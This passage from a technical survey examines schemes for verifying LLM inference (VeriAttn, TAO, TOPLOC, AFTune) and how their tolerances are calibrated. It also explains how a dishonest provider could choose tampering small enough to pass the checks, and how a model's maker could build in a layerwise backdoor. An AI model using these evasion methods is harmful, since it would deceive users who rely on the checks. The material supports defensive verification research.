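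If one row of Û is wrong and its error vector has length r, the difference in that row is normally distributed with standard deviation r. An error ten times as large as the tolerance passes one test about 8% of the time and ten independent tests about once in 10¹¹. Closer to the tolerance, whether an error is caught depends more on chance. An error equal to the tolerance passes all ten tests about 2% of the time, and one half that size passes all ten about 63% of the time.

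Exponentials need a different test because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, not their sum. VeriAttn uses this property. For each score sᵢ, the program picks a secret whole number aᵢ between 1 and some maximum N. It raises the claimed exponential ŷᵢ to the power aᵢ, multiplies the results and takes the logarithm. If the GPU computed the exponentials correctly, this logarithm should equal the sum of all the aᵢsᵢ, apart from rounding. The difference is called the residual. The program needs only one logarithm per row instead of thousands of exponentials. It can also compute the sum of the aᵢsᵢ directly from the attention inputs, without computing each score.

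For example, let the scores be 1, 2 and 0.5 and the secret numbers 3, 1 and 2. The sum is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 6. If the exponentials are correct, raising each to its secret number and multiplying the results gives e⁶, whose logarithm is also 6. If the GPU's first exponential is 1% too large, the logarithm rises by 3 × ln 1.01, or about 0.03.

A wrong result can pass in two ways. One is exact cancellation, which requires at least two altered exponentials. In the example, the GPU could make the first exponential 1% too large and divide the second by 1.01³, and the two changes would cancel. Choosing these changes deliberately requires knowing that the first secret number is three times the second. If the changes are chosen without knowing the secret numbers, the chance of exact cancellation is at most 1/N, because once the other secret numbers are fixed, at most one value of the last one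 makes the changes cancel.

A change can also go undetected because its residual is within the tolerance. Chen and colleagues count such changes as ordinary floating-point noise, so their bound on the probability of accepting a wrong result doesn't cover them. They include changes that nearly cancel, which are much more common than changes that cancel exactly. Suppose that N is 1,000 and the GPU multiplies one exponential by 1.01 and divides another by 1.01. The two secret numbers have a 0.1% chance of being equal, but about a 2% chance of differing by at most 10, which makes the residual less than 0.1. Whether a residual of that size passes depends on the tolerance.

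Larger residuals can also pass by chance, because VeriAttn multiplies the residual by a secret random number before comparing it with the tolerance, and that number is sometimes close to zero. Repeating the test makes this unlikely, but the residual is already a single number, so comparing it directly with the tolerance would avoid the problem.

Chen and colleagues set each tolerance to twice the largest residual they saw in honest runs. They tested the checks on Qwen3-14B with a prompt of 6,000 tokens. Checking the exponentials took 0.12 seconds, compared with 2.34 seconds to recompute them on the CPU, and checking the weighted sums took 0.036 seconds, compared with 0.41. For the generation of a token with 10,000 tokens in the KV cache, the checks were 14 to 16 times faster than recomputation. Across prompt processing and generation, the checks rejected all 4,000 corrupted results and accepted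 all 4,000 honest ones.

The corrupted results in these tests were easy to detect. The tests changed randomly chosen numbers by 1%, or by 0.01 if the number was smaller than 1. An exponential of 0.001 would become either 0.011, which is eleven times the correct value, or negative, which the program rejects immediately. The tests show that the checks catch random faults of this size, but not whether they would catch carefully chosen changes to a GPU's results.

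### What the two schemes assume

| | TAO | VeriAttn |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | fp32, rounding to the nearest value | 16-bit GPU results, with residuals computed in fp32 |
| Access to weights | Challengers and committee members need the weights and the graph | Only the provider's server needs the weights |
| Honest people | A majority of the committee, whenever it has to vote | No committee |
| Other trust | A reliable coordinator, and someone who reruns requests | The CPU's isolation, and random numbers that stay secret from the GPU |

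TAO is designed mainly for models with public weights. The owner of a closed model could give a few verifiers access to the weights, but users would then have to trust those verifiers.

A random committee can have a dishonest majority even if most of the pool it is drawn from is honest. If a fifth of the pool is dishonest, this happens to about 3% of seven-member committees. A larger committee reduces this risk and adds little computation, because each member reruns only one operator.

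VeriAttn relies on trust in the CPU's manufacturer instead of on the committee. The secret random numbers must also stay hidden from the GPU. The program draws them in advance and reuses the same vectors across generated tokens, so a leak would let the GPU forge every later result that depends on them. Chen and colleagues' threat model excludes side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a chip through clues such as timing.

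## How tolerances are calibrated

Verifiers usually calibrate their tolerances because theoretical rounding bounds are too loose for most checks. They run the claimed configuration honestly many times, record how much the results differ, and use those measurements to set a threshold.

Raising the threshold rejects fewer honest answers but accepts more dishonest ones. Suppose honest answers score 10 on average, answers from a quantized model score 16, and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 13 rejects 7% of the honest answers and accepts 7% of the quantized ones. A threshold of 15 rejects only 0.6% of the honest answers but accepts 31% of the quantized ones. To reduce both errors, the verifier needs more evidence. Averaging the scores of four answers halves the standard deviation, and both error rates at a threshold of 13 then fall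 to about 0.1%.

Calibration mostly controls the false positive rate, because a verifier can collect as many honest runs as its resources allow but cannot collect examples of every way to cheat. Developers then test the threshold against the cheats they have thought of.

### Fixed cut-offs in TOPLOC

TOPLOC compares the 128 largest numbers in the provider's hidden states with the verifier's. For bf16 inference, it rejects a fingerprint with more than 38 exponent mismatches, a mean mantissa difference above 10, or a median mantissa difference above 8. *TOPLOC* reports worst values of 28, 6.3 and 4 in honest runs. The dishonest runs that came closest to passing used a secret instruction to praise tacos and had at least 67 exponent mismatches, while runs with a swapped model had at least 125.

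Any cut-off from 28 to 66 mismatches would have separated these runs perfectly. Ong and colleagues chose 38 after examining the same error statistics that they present as evidence of 100% accuracy, so the result does not measure how often that cut-off would fail on new data. It does show that honest and dishonest runs did not overlap in these experiments, and the gap was very large for swapped models.

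A cut-off can depend heavily on which configurations the developers test. Honest runs produced at most 20 mismatches across nine combinations of A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs, but reached 28 in two of the nine combinations of attention software, both with FlashAttention on the provider's side. The developers set the cut-off at 1.36 times the highest honest count. If they had tested only the GPU combinations and applied the same margin, they would have set it at 27 and rejected the honest runs with 28 mismatches.

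A cleaner procedure fixes the threshold first and then tests it on fresh runs. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) does this for a test that checks bf16 matrix multiplications by comparing sums over their entries. The study used 2,000 correct multiplications to estimate the noise and a separate 20,000 to measure false positives. The nearest equivalent for TOPLOC is Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project, where it rejected 37 of four million texts, although the company may have adjusted the thresholds by then. The fresh test for missed cheating was a set of attacks by Baser and colleagues, many of which passed.

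The exact cut-off matters little when honest and dishonest runs are far apart. When the verifier computes in fp32, TOPLOC allows a mean mantissa difference of up to 256. The worst honest fp32 run reached 180, while every bf16 run exceeded 27,000. But in preliminary experiments with FP8 inference, the margin between honest and dishonest runs was small. Ong and colleagues suggest that the verifier may then need to use the provider's exact device and attention software, or set a separate threshold for each answer based on how unstable its computation looks.

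Honest answers are also more likely to fail a cut-off when they are long. TOPLOC makes one fingerprint for every 32 tokens, so the 512-token answers in the GPU tests had 16 each. If one honest fingerprint in 10,000 failed at random, and one failure were enough to reject an answer, the verifier would reject 0.16% of honest answers of this length. It would reject 9.5% of honest 32,000-token answers from a reasoning model. The mantissa differences also grow moderately towards the end of a long text, since later tokens depend on more cached values that contain errors.

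### Learning a boundary from pooled runs

Karvonen and colleagues set the boundary by training a simple classifier for each type of cheating to separate batches of honest tokens from batches of dishonest ones. They pooled the scores from several honest setups, using half of the tokens for training and half for testing. The main pool for Qwen3-30B-A3B contained runs on one H200, four H200s, one A100 and four A100s.

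A token's Token-DiFR score measures how far it was from being the token the shared seed selects. Honest tokens occasionally have very high scores, and clipping the scores before averaging them over a batch limits the effect of these tokens. Clipping replaces every score above a chosen percentile of the honest scores with the value at that percentile. For Llama-3.1-8B, one honest token with a score of 4.28 adds 0.0043 to the average of a 1,000-token batch, while the average for a provider with an FP8 KV cache is about 0.01. Clipping at 0.12, the 99.9th percentile of honest scores, reduces that token's contribution to 0.00012.

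Clipping also reduces large dishonest scores, but a verifier can still see how often they occur. With the FP8 cache, more than 1% of tokens scored above 0.24, so a batch of 1,000 has roughly ten or more at the cap, compared with about one in an honest batch. In some tests, a well-chosen clipping point reduced the number of tokens needed for detection by more than a factor of five. Clipping at the 99.9th percentile generally worked well for detecting quantization, and clipping at the 99.999th worked well for rare bugs. A verifier can run a detector for each, but every detector adds false alarms. Five detectors that each reject 1% of honest batches could together reject up to 5%.

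A larger batch reduces the random variation in its average but not the consistent differences between honest setups. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the unclipped average was 0.02 on a single A100 and close to zero on an H200. As batches grow, each setup's scores gather around their own average, and the threshold has to stay above the highest of these averages. A cheat on an H200 that raises the average by less than the gap between the two GPUs will therefore pass, however many tokens the verifier collects.

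The 1% target for the false positive rate applies to the whole pool. If four setups contribute equally and all the false positives come from the noisiest one, that setup has a false positive rate of 4%. Each provider usually runs a single setup, so a provider that uses the noisiest one will fail repeatedly.

The 1% figure is uncertain for large batches. The honest test data for Qwen3-30B-A3B would fill only about 125 batches of 10,000 tokens without reusing any, so 1% of them is about one batch. The batches also mixed tokens drawn at random from many answers. If some texts are noisier than others, a batch taken from a single conversation will vary more, and the verifier will reject honest conversations more often than it did in the tests.

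A pooled baseline can even make a method appear to detect something it cannot. Activation-DiFR cannot detect a wrong sampling seed, yet its ordinary AUC for runs with the wrong seed was between 0.85 and 0.87. Those runs all used one H200, while the honest pool mixed several setups, so the classifier was probably detecting the difference in hardware. Karvonen and colleagues describe the same effect for cross-entropy. The effect largely disappears when they count only results at false positive rates below 1%.

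### Deciding which runs are honest

One of the honest setups in these tests used Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, with the same weights, precision and sampling settings. The two 8-billion-parameter models scored about the same as in other honest runs, but Qwen3-30B-A3B did not, as these Token-DiFR scores show.

| Qwen3-30B-A3B run | Average score | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Tokens outside the verifier's sampling filters |
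|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, vLLM, one H200 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Honest, vLLM, one A100 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 4.02 | 0.11% |
| Honest, Hugging Face, one H200 | 0.06 | 2.26 | 5.24 | 0.24% |
| FP8 KV cache | 0.02 | 0.52 | 1.80 | 0.40% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.05 | 1.35 | 3.07 | 1.14% |

The team decided that noise as large as an FP8 cache produces was too large to accept as honest, so it left the Hugging Face runs out of the main pool and reported them separately. These runs diverged even more than the model with 4-bit weights, by the averages and percentiles in the table. The cause is unclear, but it could be the mixture-of-experts design or some detail of how the two programs implement it.

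With the Hugging Face runs in the pool, the verifier could no longer easily detect the FP8 cache. It still detected 4-bit weights with modest batch sizes, probably because quantization causes smaller but more frequent errors. The 4-bit model's tokens differed from the verifier's at 7% of positions, compared with 5% for Hugging Face, and fell outside the verifier's filters almost five times as often.

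The false positive rate therefore depends on which software the user chooses to accept, and measurements can't settle that choice. A provider that ran Qwen3-30B-A3B in Hugging Face's software would be following the claimed configuration as most people understand it, but would probably still fail verification. The 1% target does not count that failure, because the team had removed such runs from the pool. Accepting them would protect this provider but also let others use an FP8 cache unnoticed. Karvonen and colleagues leave the choice to the user. Either way, it seems fairer to name the accepted software in the claimed configuration than to let a provider learn of the choice by failing verification.

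They also propose a simpler calibration that needs no pool. The verifier picks one reference setup, changes it by an amount it is willing to tolerate, such as an FP8 cache or a temperature of 1.1, and flags only providers that deviate from the reference more than the changed setup does. The threshold therefore doesn't depend on how noisy honest hardware is. However, every provider can then make a change of that size without being flagged.

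### Percentile profiles in TAO

Yao and colleagues calibrate each operator separately. They run the model on the same inputs on four types of GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100) and compare every pair. An operator's output may contain millions of numbers, and its shape changes with the length of the input, so TAO cannot set a threshold for each number. Instead, it records a profile of the differences at 22 percentiles from the 1st to the 100th. If yᵢ(j, s) is the output of operator *i* on GPU type *j* for input *s*, the threshold at percentile *p* is

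τᵢ(p) = 3 × max over s, j, k of Percentileₚ |yᵢ(j, s) − yᵢ(k, s)|.

A second set of thresholds uses relative differences. A result fails if it exceeds any threshold at any percentile.

Suppose the largest 95th percentile in calibration was 4 × 10⁻⁶. The threshold is then 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and a result fails if more than about 5% of its numbers differ by more than this. The profile therefore limits both how large the differences are and how many numbers may have them, so a provider cannot introduce into every number the large errors that are allowed only in a few.

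With 50 inputs and six pairs of GPU types, each threshold comes from 300 comparisons. To check that 50 inputs were enough, Yao and colleagues tracked the median difference for each operator as they added inputs. For 90% of operators, the median drifted by at most 5% over the last ten inputs, no single input could move it by more than 2%, its last few steps were at most 3%, and it varied by at most 11% between groups of ten consecutive inputs.

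These tests support the median, but TAO sets its thresholds from the maximum, which is much less stable. If noise levels are equally likely to appear in any order, the chance that the next input's noise exceeds the largest of 50 earlier values is 1 in 51, or about 2%. The factor of 3 should prevent most of these false alarms, but the exact share depends on how rare extreme noise is. If the chance of exceeding a given level is inversely proportional to the square of that level, the factor reduces the 2% to about 0.2%. The published stability figures cover only the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles, so they provide little evidence about extremes.

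Yao and colleagues also ran 1,000 honest inputs per model through the whole procedure and saw no false disputes, even without the factor of 3. By the calculation above, about 20 of the 1,000 should exceed a single threshold. One possible explanation is that the noisiest pair of GPUs sets each threshold, while most honest runs involve a quieter pair. Another is that a dispute begins only if the model's final output exceeds its thresholds, so the procedure may never have checked honest runs against the thresholds for the thousands of earlier operators.

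The calibrated tolerances also seem looser than the final check requires. Calibration compares complete runs of the model, so the differences measured at each operator include errors carried over from earlier operators. The final check starts from agreed inputs and therefore concerns only one operator's own rounding. The looser tolerances protect honest providers, but they also let a dishonest one deviate slightly more without being caught.

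*Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) sets each operator's tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the errors of correct kernels. In a set of runs on RTX 3060 GPUs, these tighter tolerances caught 82.4% of the results from faulty kernels, 9.3 percentage points more than the previous tolerances. But they also flagged 20 of 1,882 correct results (1.1%), where the previous tolerances flagged none. That rate of false alarms is acceptable in a test suite for developers, because someone will look at each warning, but not in a protocol that takes a deposit for each flagged result.

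### What a clean test leaves open

A test can produce no false alarms even when the false positive rate is above zero. If the true rate were 0.3%, 1,000 independent honest runs would have a 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of producing no false alarms. As a rule of thumb, *n* runs without a false alarm rule out rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Yao and colleagues' test is therefore compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that checked 50,000 honest requests a day would wrongly dispute about 150 of them. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the developers would need about 300,000 runs without a false alarm.

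The 1% false positive rate that Karvonen and colleagues use to compare methods would be too high for automatic penalties. Over 10,000 honest batches, it would produce about 100 false accusations. If another 100 batches were dishonest and the verifier caught every one, about half of its accusations would still be wrong.

If the false alarms are random, a verifier could reduce the expected number of false accusations from 100 to one by accusing a provider only after two independent batches fail. A second batch helps much less if the provider's hardware or software causes the false alarms, because it will probably fail for the same reason as the first. Before accusing anyone, the verifier would do better to replay the text on the same type of GPU and software that the provider uses.

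The 3/*n* rule also assumes that future requests resemble the test. A thousand inputs from one dataset on four types of GPU provide little evidence about a fifth type or a different kind of text.

### Prompts that amplify noise

The noise in honest inference depends on the prompt in ways that are hard to predict. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of the top token varied when only the batch size changed. With two GPUs and bf16, the standard deviation for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, averaged 0.33 percentage points on competition mathematics and 0.48 on easy programming problems. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the mathematics was noisier, at 0.54 compared with 0.36 for the programming. A tolerance calibrated on one type of task could therefore be too tight for another, and the task that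 needs the looser tolerance may differ between models.

A customer who searches for noisy prompts might get a refund or a share of the penalty when an honest provider fails the check. Ong and colleagues suggest that such prompts could work by making large values cancel early in the computation, leaving mostly rounding error that spreads through a long answer.

*Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) suggests that such a search is feasible for models that accept images. The method starts from an ordinary prompt with a picture and adjusts the pixels to try to make small numerical errors have a large effect on the output. It chooses the adjustments using gradients, so it needs access to the weights. Most attacks of this kind try to make the model's answer wrong instead. The study measured the damage to the models' performance and did not attack a verifier, but the same pictures would probably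 increase the disagreement between honest runs.

Raising the threshold to cover the worst prompts would also let dishonest providers deviate more on ordinary ones without being detected. Setting a threshold for each prompt avoids this. The verifier could replay the text under several batch sizes and accept larger differences only where its own runs disagree. This multiplies the computation needed for verification, and a provider that can send itself requests could exploit this method by choosing unstable prompts to get a wide tolerance.

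### When hardware and software change

A calibration describes the systems it was measured on. *Calibrating the Checksum* reports measurements from only one Tesla T4 GPU, with one driver, one version of NVIDIA's CUDA software and one build of PyTorch. All 44 test cases gave identical bits every time on that machine, but the paper warns against assuming the same of any other hardware.

Yao and colleagues call the resulting maintenance "calibration churn". A new GPU, kernel or library can move honest results outside the old thresholds and cause disputes in which nobody cheated. They recommend approving families of configurations in advance and calibrating for each. If an honest result from a new system exceeds the thresholds, the parties settle that dispute and then update the thresholds for that type of system. Separate thresholds are important because TAO's rule takes the maximum over all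 pairs of GPU types, so adding a type can raise a shared threshold but never lower it. Going from four types to ten would increase the number of pairs from six to 45.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) measured the downside of accepting a wider range of systems. They studied quantized model files in the GGUF format, which many people download to run models on their own computers. These files often come from someone other than the model's publisher, so a user may want to quantize the original weights again and compare the files. Honest copies can differ because some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds only once, which can change the scale the quantizer picks for a block of weights.

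Two honest builds for the same type of processor differed in 0.22% of the weights in a 4-bit file, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the surrounding weights. Tampering with a 4-bit weight moves it by at least one quantization step, which was typically 0.27 standard deviations. Liu and Tsai therefore set a threshold of 0.1 standard deviations and counted the weights that had moved by more than that. For these two builds, about 0.018% of weights exceeded the threshold without tampering, and the count reliably revealed tampering with 0.02% of the weights or more.

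Other pairs of honest builds differed more, with up to 0.19% of weights over the per-weight limit. A verifier that doesn't know which build produced a file has to allow for all of them. Liu and Tsai set the threshold for the whole model at 0.19%, the largest honest value among five pairs, and it detected tampering that affected at least 0.2% of the weights. They point out that the threshold flags none of those five pairs "by construction", and they also tested it on a published file kept out of the calibration, which passed at 0.13%.

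The wider tolerance raised the smallest detectable amount of tampering tenfold. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the number of randomly placed one-step edits that could go unnoticed rose from about 200,000 to about two million. A verifier could use the narrower tolerance if publishers recorded the compiler settings and processor type with each file, which would take at most two lines of text.

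## Deliberate changes small enough to pass

A calibrated tolerance is based on how much results from honest providers differ by accident. A dishonest provider can choose a deviation within that tolerance and pass. The harm this deviation can do depends on its direction as well as its size, but most tolerances limit only the size.

### Size and direction

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, so a deviation from it has a length and a direction. Suppose the verifier accepts any deviation up to length r. For small deviations, an output such as the gap between two logits changes almost linearly. If the vector g lists how strongly the gap responds to each of the 4,096 numbers, a deviation δ changes the gap by

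g·δ = ‖g‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between g and δ. A deviation of length r in the direction of g changes the gap by r‖g‖, the largest amount possible. A random direction is nearly at right angles to g. The square of its cosine averages 1/4,096, so a random deviation of length r typically changes the gap by r‖g‖/√4,096, or r‖g‖/64. The aligned deviation moves the output 64 times as far, although both have the same length.

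For example, if honest noise typically changes the gap by 0.05, an aligned deviation of equal length changes it by 3.2. That is enough for a candidate with 5% of the probability to overtake one with 95%, because ln(95/5) is about 2.9. A verifier that measures only distance would measure the same value in both cases.

Research on image classifiers established this relation. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a 2,500-dimensional example in which a linear classifier withstood random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest deliberate change that altered its answer. The ratio is below √2,500 = 50 because the study required the noise to leave 99% of answers unchanged. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) also covers attackers who control only some directions. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change about ten times as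 long as an attacker who can use all of them. Purely random noise in 4,096 dimensions would have to be about 64 times as long as the smallest deliberate change.

Limiting each number's deviation separately helps little, because errors with random signs mostly cancel, while errors with chosen signs all push the output the same way. If every number may deviate by the same small amount, chosen errors move the output up to 64 times as far as random ones, or about 51 times as far if the sensitivities in g follow a normal distribution. The gap widens further across 1,000 equally influential operators, where random errors add up to about 32 times the effect of one operator's error and chosen errors add up to 1,000 times.

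We therefore can't infer much about the worst case from honest noise. But these ratios don't mean the worst case is harmful, since 64 times a negligible effect may still be negligible. Whether it is harmful depends on the model and the width of the tolerance, so researchers have to test it.

### Attempts to get past TAO

Yao and colleagues ran such tests on TAO, their protocol for settling disputes one operator at a time. They assumed a provider that knows the weights, the input, the thresholds and the dispute rules. It can alter intermediate results, but not the weights or the model's structure. In each attempt, they tried to make a particular wrong answer overtake the model's own answer while keeping every operator within its tolerance. The answer was the next token for Qwen3-8B, the category of a text for BERT-large, and the category of a picture for the image classifier ResNet-152.

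For each input, the team sorted the wrong answers into five groups by how far they trailed the model's answer and drew one at random from each group. This gave 1,250 attempts per model against the calibrated thresholds and 2,500 against each type of theoretical bound. The table shows the share that succeeded, with the range across the five groups.

| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
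|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilistic bounds | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Deterministic bounds | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |

The deterministic bounds let through an average of 30.6% of attempts on BERT-large and 9.1% on Qwen3-8B across the five groups. The probabilistic bounds let through 1.5% on Qwen3-8B, or 38 of 2,500. The calibrated thresholds let none through, even with TAO's safety factor of 3.

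None of the 1,250 attempts succeeded, so by the 3/*n* rule, the success rate of similar attempts is below about 0.24% with 95% confidence. But the attempts came from only 250 inputs, and if success depends mainly on the input, the limit is closer to 1.2%. Both figures apply only to the search method that the team used, so they don't rule out harmful changes that another method could find.

The choice of target tokens also limits what the Qwen3-8B result can show. The model's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so even the closest group contained some 30,000, nearly all of them absurd continuations. The published averages imply that the target in this group typically trailed the leading token by about 18 logits, which makes it tens of millions of times less probable. With the safety factor of 3, the failed attempts still narrowed this gap by 2.05 logits on average, enough to reverse a choice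 between two tokens with probabilities of 88% and 12%. The gap may shift less for plausible tokens than it did for these improbable ones, but the tests don't show that the thresholds would prevent a switch from one plausible token to another.

The BERT-large results are stronger evidence because the model classifies inputs into a small number of categories, so the closest group contained real competitors. The failed attempts narrowed the gap by less than 1%.

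All of these tests used fp32, and each test on Qwen3-8B covered one predicted token. A provider generating a long answer could attempt a deliberate change at every token.

### The case for fp32

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares honest noise with the size of harmful changes at different precisions. Its system, AFTune, lets customers audit the fine-tuning and inference of closed models. The provider divides the model's layers into blocks, stores the hidden states at the block boundaries and sends the customer their hashes. The customer then picks some blocks to audit. A trusted execution environment on the provider's side, which keeps the weights secret from the customer, recomputes each chosen block from its recorded input. The stored data must match its hash exactly, but the recomputed output only has to be within a relative tolerance of the recorded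 one.

To find out whether a provider could exploit this tolerance, Jin and colleagues searched for small changes to the hidden states that altered the model's output. In bf16, many of the changes that worked were within or near the range of honest recomputation errors. In that case, a threshold loose enough to accept honest results would also accept harmful changes.

In fp32, the honest errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than in bf16. They were also orders of magnitude smaller than the smallest harmful change the team found in any configuration. 64-bit numbers widened this margin beyond what verification needs. The team therefore recommends fp32 as the minimum precision for verifying inference.

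The evidence against bf16 is stronger than the evidence for fp32, because the bf16 tests produced actual changes about the same size as honest noise, while the fp32 margin depends on how good the search was. A better search would have to find changes orders of magnitude smaller to close that margin. A provider that altered several boundaries at once might also need a smaller change at each.

Jin and colleagues point out that finding a suitable change takes time, and customers usually expect an answer at once. They call this a practical mitigation "rather than a security guarantee", and they don't use it to justify bf16. Time pressure doesn't protect a customer who submits a large batch of prompts and collects the answers the next day, or one whose prompt the provider can predict.

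The precision requirement applies to hidden states during inference. When the team instead altered the model's weights during training, the changes needed to cause harm were orders of magnitude larger than the honest errors, even in bf16.

Moving inference to fp32 would slow decoding considerably. Using fp32 only for the verifier's recomputation would avoid this slowdown but leave the provider's bf16 rounding errors in place.

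### A contrary result in distributed inference

*The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) examined models split among several workers. It found that changes no larger than ordinary hardware variation could disable a model's output, and that existing checks seldom identified the worker responsible. Random changes of the same size left the models' task scores largely intact, so the direction of the changes caused the damage.

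The two studies differ in at least three ways that may explain why this result seems to contradict TAO's. The November study used bf16, while TAO's tests used fp32. It also applied its checks after many layers, where one worker hands over to the next, whereas TAO can check every operator. Rounding errors build up over successive layers, so a check after many layers needs a wider tolerance. Finally, the attacker in the November study only wanted to make the output useless, which may take a smaller change than promoting a random wrong answer.

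Precision is probably the most important of these differences. AFTune found a similar contrast between bf16 and fp32 using the same kind of check and attack for both. TAO's results also support this. Its theoretical bounds for Qwen3-8B are 100 to 1,000 times wider than the differences between honest GPUs, and some attempts got past them even in fp32. Honest noise is larger in bf16 than in fp32 by an even greater factor, so thresholds calibrated on bf16 runs would probably let some attempts through too.

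Where the check is made may matter less than it appears to, because TAO's calibrated thresholds also allow for errors carried over from earlier operators. Neither study varied precision, where the check was made and aim separately, so we can't tell from their results how much each one contributes. Repeating the November tests in fp32 would answer the most important part of the question.

The changes in the November study only had to match honest noise in overall length. Honest errors also have a typical spread, with many small deviations and a few large ones. A limit on this spread, such as TAO's percentile profiles, can reject some changes that a limit on length alone would accept.

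### Small errors across many layers

Checking smaller pieces of a model doesn't guarantee that the final result is close to the correct one. Zamir (2026), in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*, considers a verifier that recomputes each layer's output from the input the provider reports for that layer and accepts an error of up to δ in each number.

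If δ is zero, only one final output can pass, because each layer's output determines the next. Zamir proves that this guarantee can fail completely for any δ above zero. For any network of a standard type, there is another that gives identical outputs when every layer computes exactly, but lets a provider obtain any final output within the model's normal range while keeping every layer's error within δ. With 20 layers and a tolerance of 0.001, the second network's weights can be of ordinary size, so it need not look unusual.

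The theorem shows that such a network exists, not that Qwen or Llama behaves this way. If the verifier checks the hash of the weights, a provider serving someone else's model can't substitute such a network. But a model's maker could build the weakness in before publishing the hash and exploit it later as the provider. Since the two networks give identical outputs, benchmarks would not reveal the difference. Experiments on ordinary models, like those with TAO and AFTune, can't rule out such a weakness.

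*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a related gap in another kind of verification, which tries to prove that a network behaves safely for every input in a range. A proof about the network's exact mathematical output may not hold for the floating-point version that people use, and a model's maker can exploit the difference.

Approximate checks can still give a guarantee if the protocol controls how errors pass from one check to the next. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, gives an interactive proof for certain large sums that allows a small error in every round. The risk of accepting a false claim depends on the ratio between that tolerance and the error in the claim, so the protocol is good at catching large errors but not errors close to the tolerance. Zamir's result concerns checks that ignore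 how errors spread, so it doesn't contradict this one.

### Blaming the wrong worker

When several workers each run some of a model's layers, a verifier that detects a wrong result must also identify who caused it. Suppose the tolerance after each worker's stage is 1%. A dishonest worker introduces a deviation of 0.9%, and the next, honest worker's layers enlarge it to 1.4%. A verifier that recomputes everything from the original prompt and blames the first worker whose output exceeds the tolerance, as in TOPLOC v2's stage-by-stage replay, will blame the honest worker.

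Such mistakes also raise the penalty needed to deter cheating, because each one punishes an honest worker and spares the dishonest one.

The verifier can avoid this by checking each worker on the input that worker received. In the example, the honest worker would then pass, because its output is correct for that input. AFTune and TAO check this way. In a chain of workers, however, this method requires storing much more data. For a model with 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, someone has to keep about 8 KB per token at every handover, compared with about 8 bytes for a TOPLOC fingerprint.

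As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, this still doesn't identify a worker whose change is within the tolerance. In the example, the dishonest worker passes too, because 0.9% is below the limit. The verifier may know that the final answer is wrong, and it can discard the answer and send the request to another group. But it has no grounds for penalizing anyone, because every worker passed its own check.

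Records from many requests could narrow the search. Suppose a coordinator assigns each request to five workers drawn at random from a pool of 100, one of whom is dishonest. The dishonest worker is in every run it disables, while each honest worker is in only about 4% of those runs. After three disabled runs, the chance that even one honest worker was in all three is below 1%. This assumes the coordinator can recognize a disabled run. Several dishonest workers would be harder to isolate.

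With a single provider, the question of blame doesn't arise, because one party is responsible for every layer.

### Unpredictable checks

*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) describes an early system for sharing a model among volunteers' machines. It recommends making test requests hard to distinguish from ordinary users' requests, so that a dishonest machine can't behave well only when tested. *VeriLLM* (2025) also considers an adversary that watches network messages and their timing to tell whether a machine is doing ordinary work or verification.

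AFTune reduces this risk by requiring the provider to send its hashes before the customer chooses which blocks to check. Jin and colleagues advise customers to audit only after all the work is finished, because earlier audits could reveal a pattern in how they choose blocks.

Suppose the provider tampers with k blocks, the customer checks a random share π of all blocks, and a check rejects a tampered block with probability q. The chance of catching the provider at least once is then about

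1 − (1 − πq)ᵏ.

Jin and colleagues' formula assumes that a check always exposes tampering, so q is 1. If the provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 1% of the blocks, the chance of detection is about 63%. If the provider tampers with only one block, the chance is 1%.

For a change within the tolerance, q is zero or close to it, so the chance of detection is close to zero even if the customer checks every block. If checks are unpredictable, a provider can't limit its cheating to blocks it knows won't be checked, but it can still make changes that would pass a check.

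### Penalties for changes that pass

Penalties have the same limitation, so Yao and colleagues rely on the cost of finding such changes to deter a provider from making them. Their calculation leaves out what the provider might gain from the altered answer itself. Let C be the cost of running the model honestly, C″ the cost of producing an altered answer that passes, and B the outside gain from it. If the check never detects the change, and wrongful penalties are rare enough to ignore, cheating pays whenever

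B > C″ − C.

Raising the penalty has no effect because it doesn't appear in this condition. B is probably close to zero for a chatbot's reply to an ordinary question, but one altered answer from a model that approves payments or screens job applicants could be worth far more than the computation needed to produce it.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) considers a "covert adversary", which follows the rules only if it is likely to be caught breaking them. One example is a state that has agreed with a rival to limit its AI development. Such an adversary has no reason to avoid a change that the checks can't detect.

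### Limiting the effect on the text

A verifier that replays the whole request can directly limit the effect of a change by checking the tokens instead of the hidden states. If the provider used a known random seed, an answer that stops immediately or turns into nonsense should contain tokens with very high Token-DiFR scores, even if every hidden state was within its tolerance.

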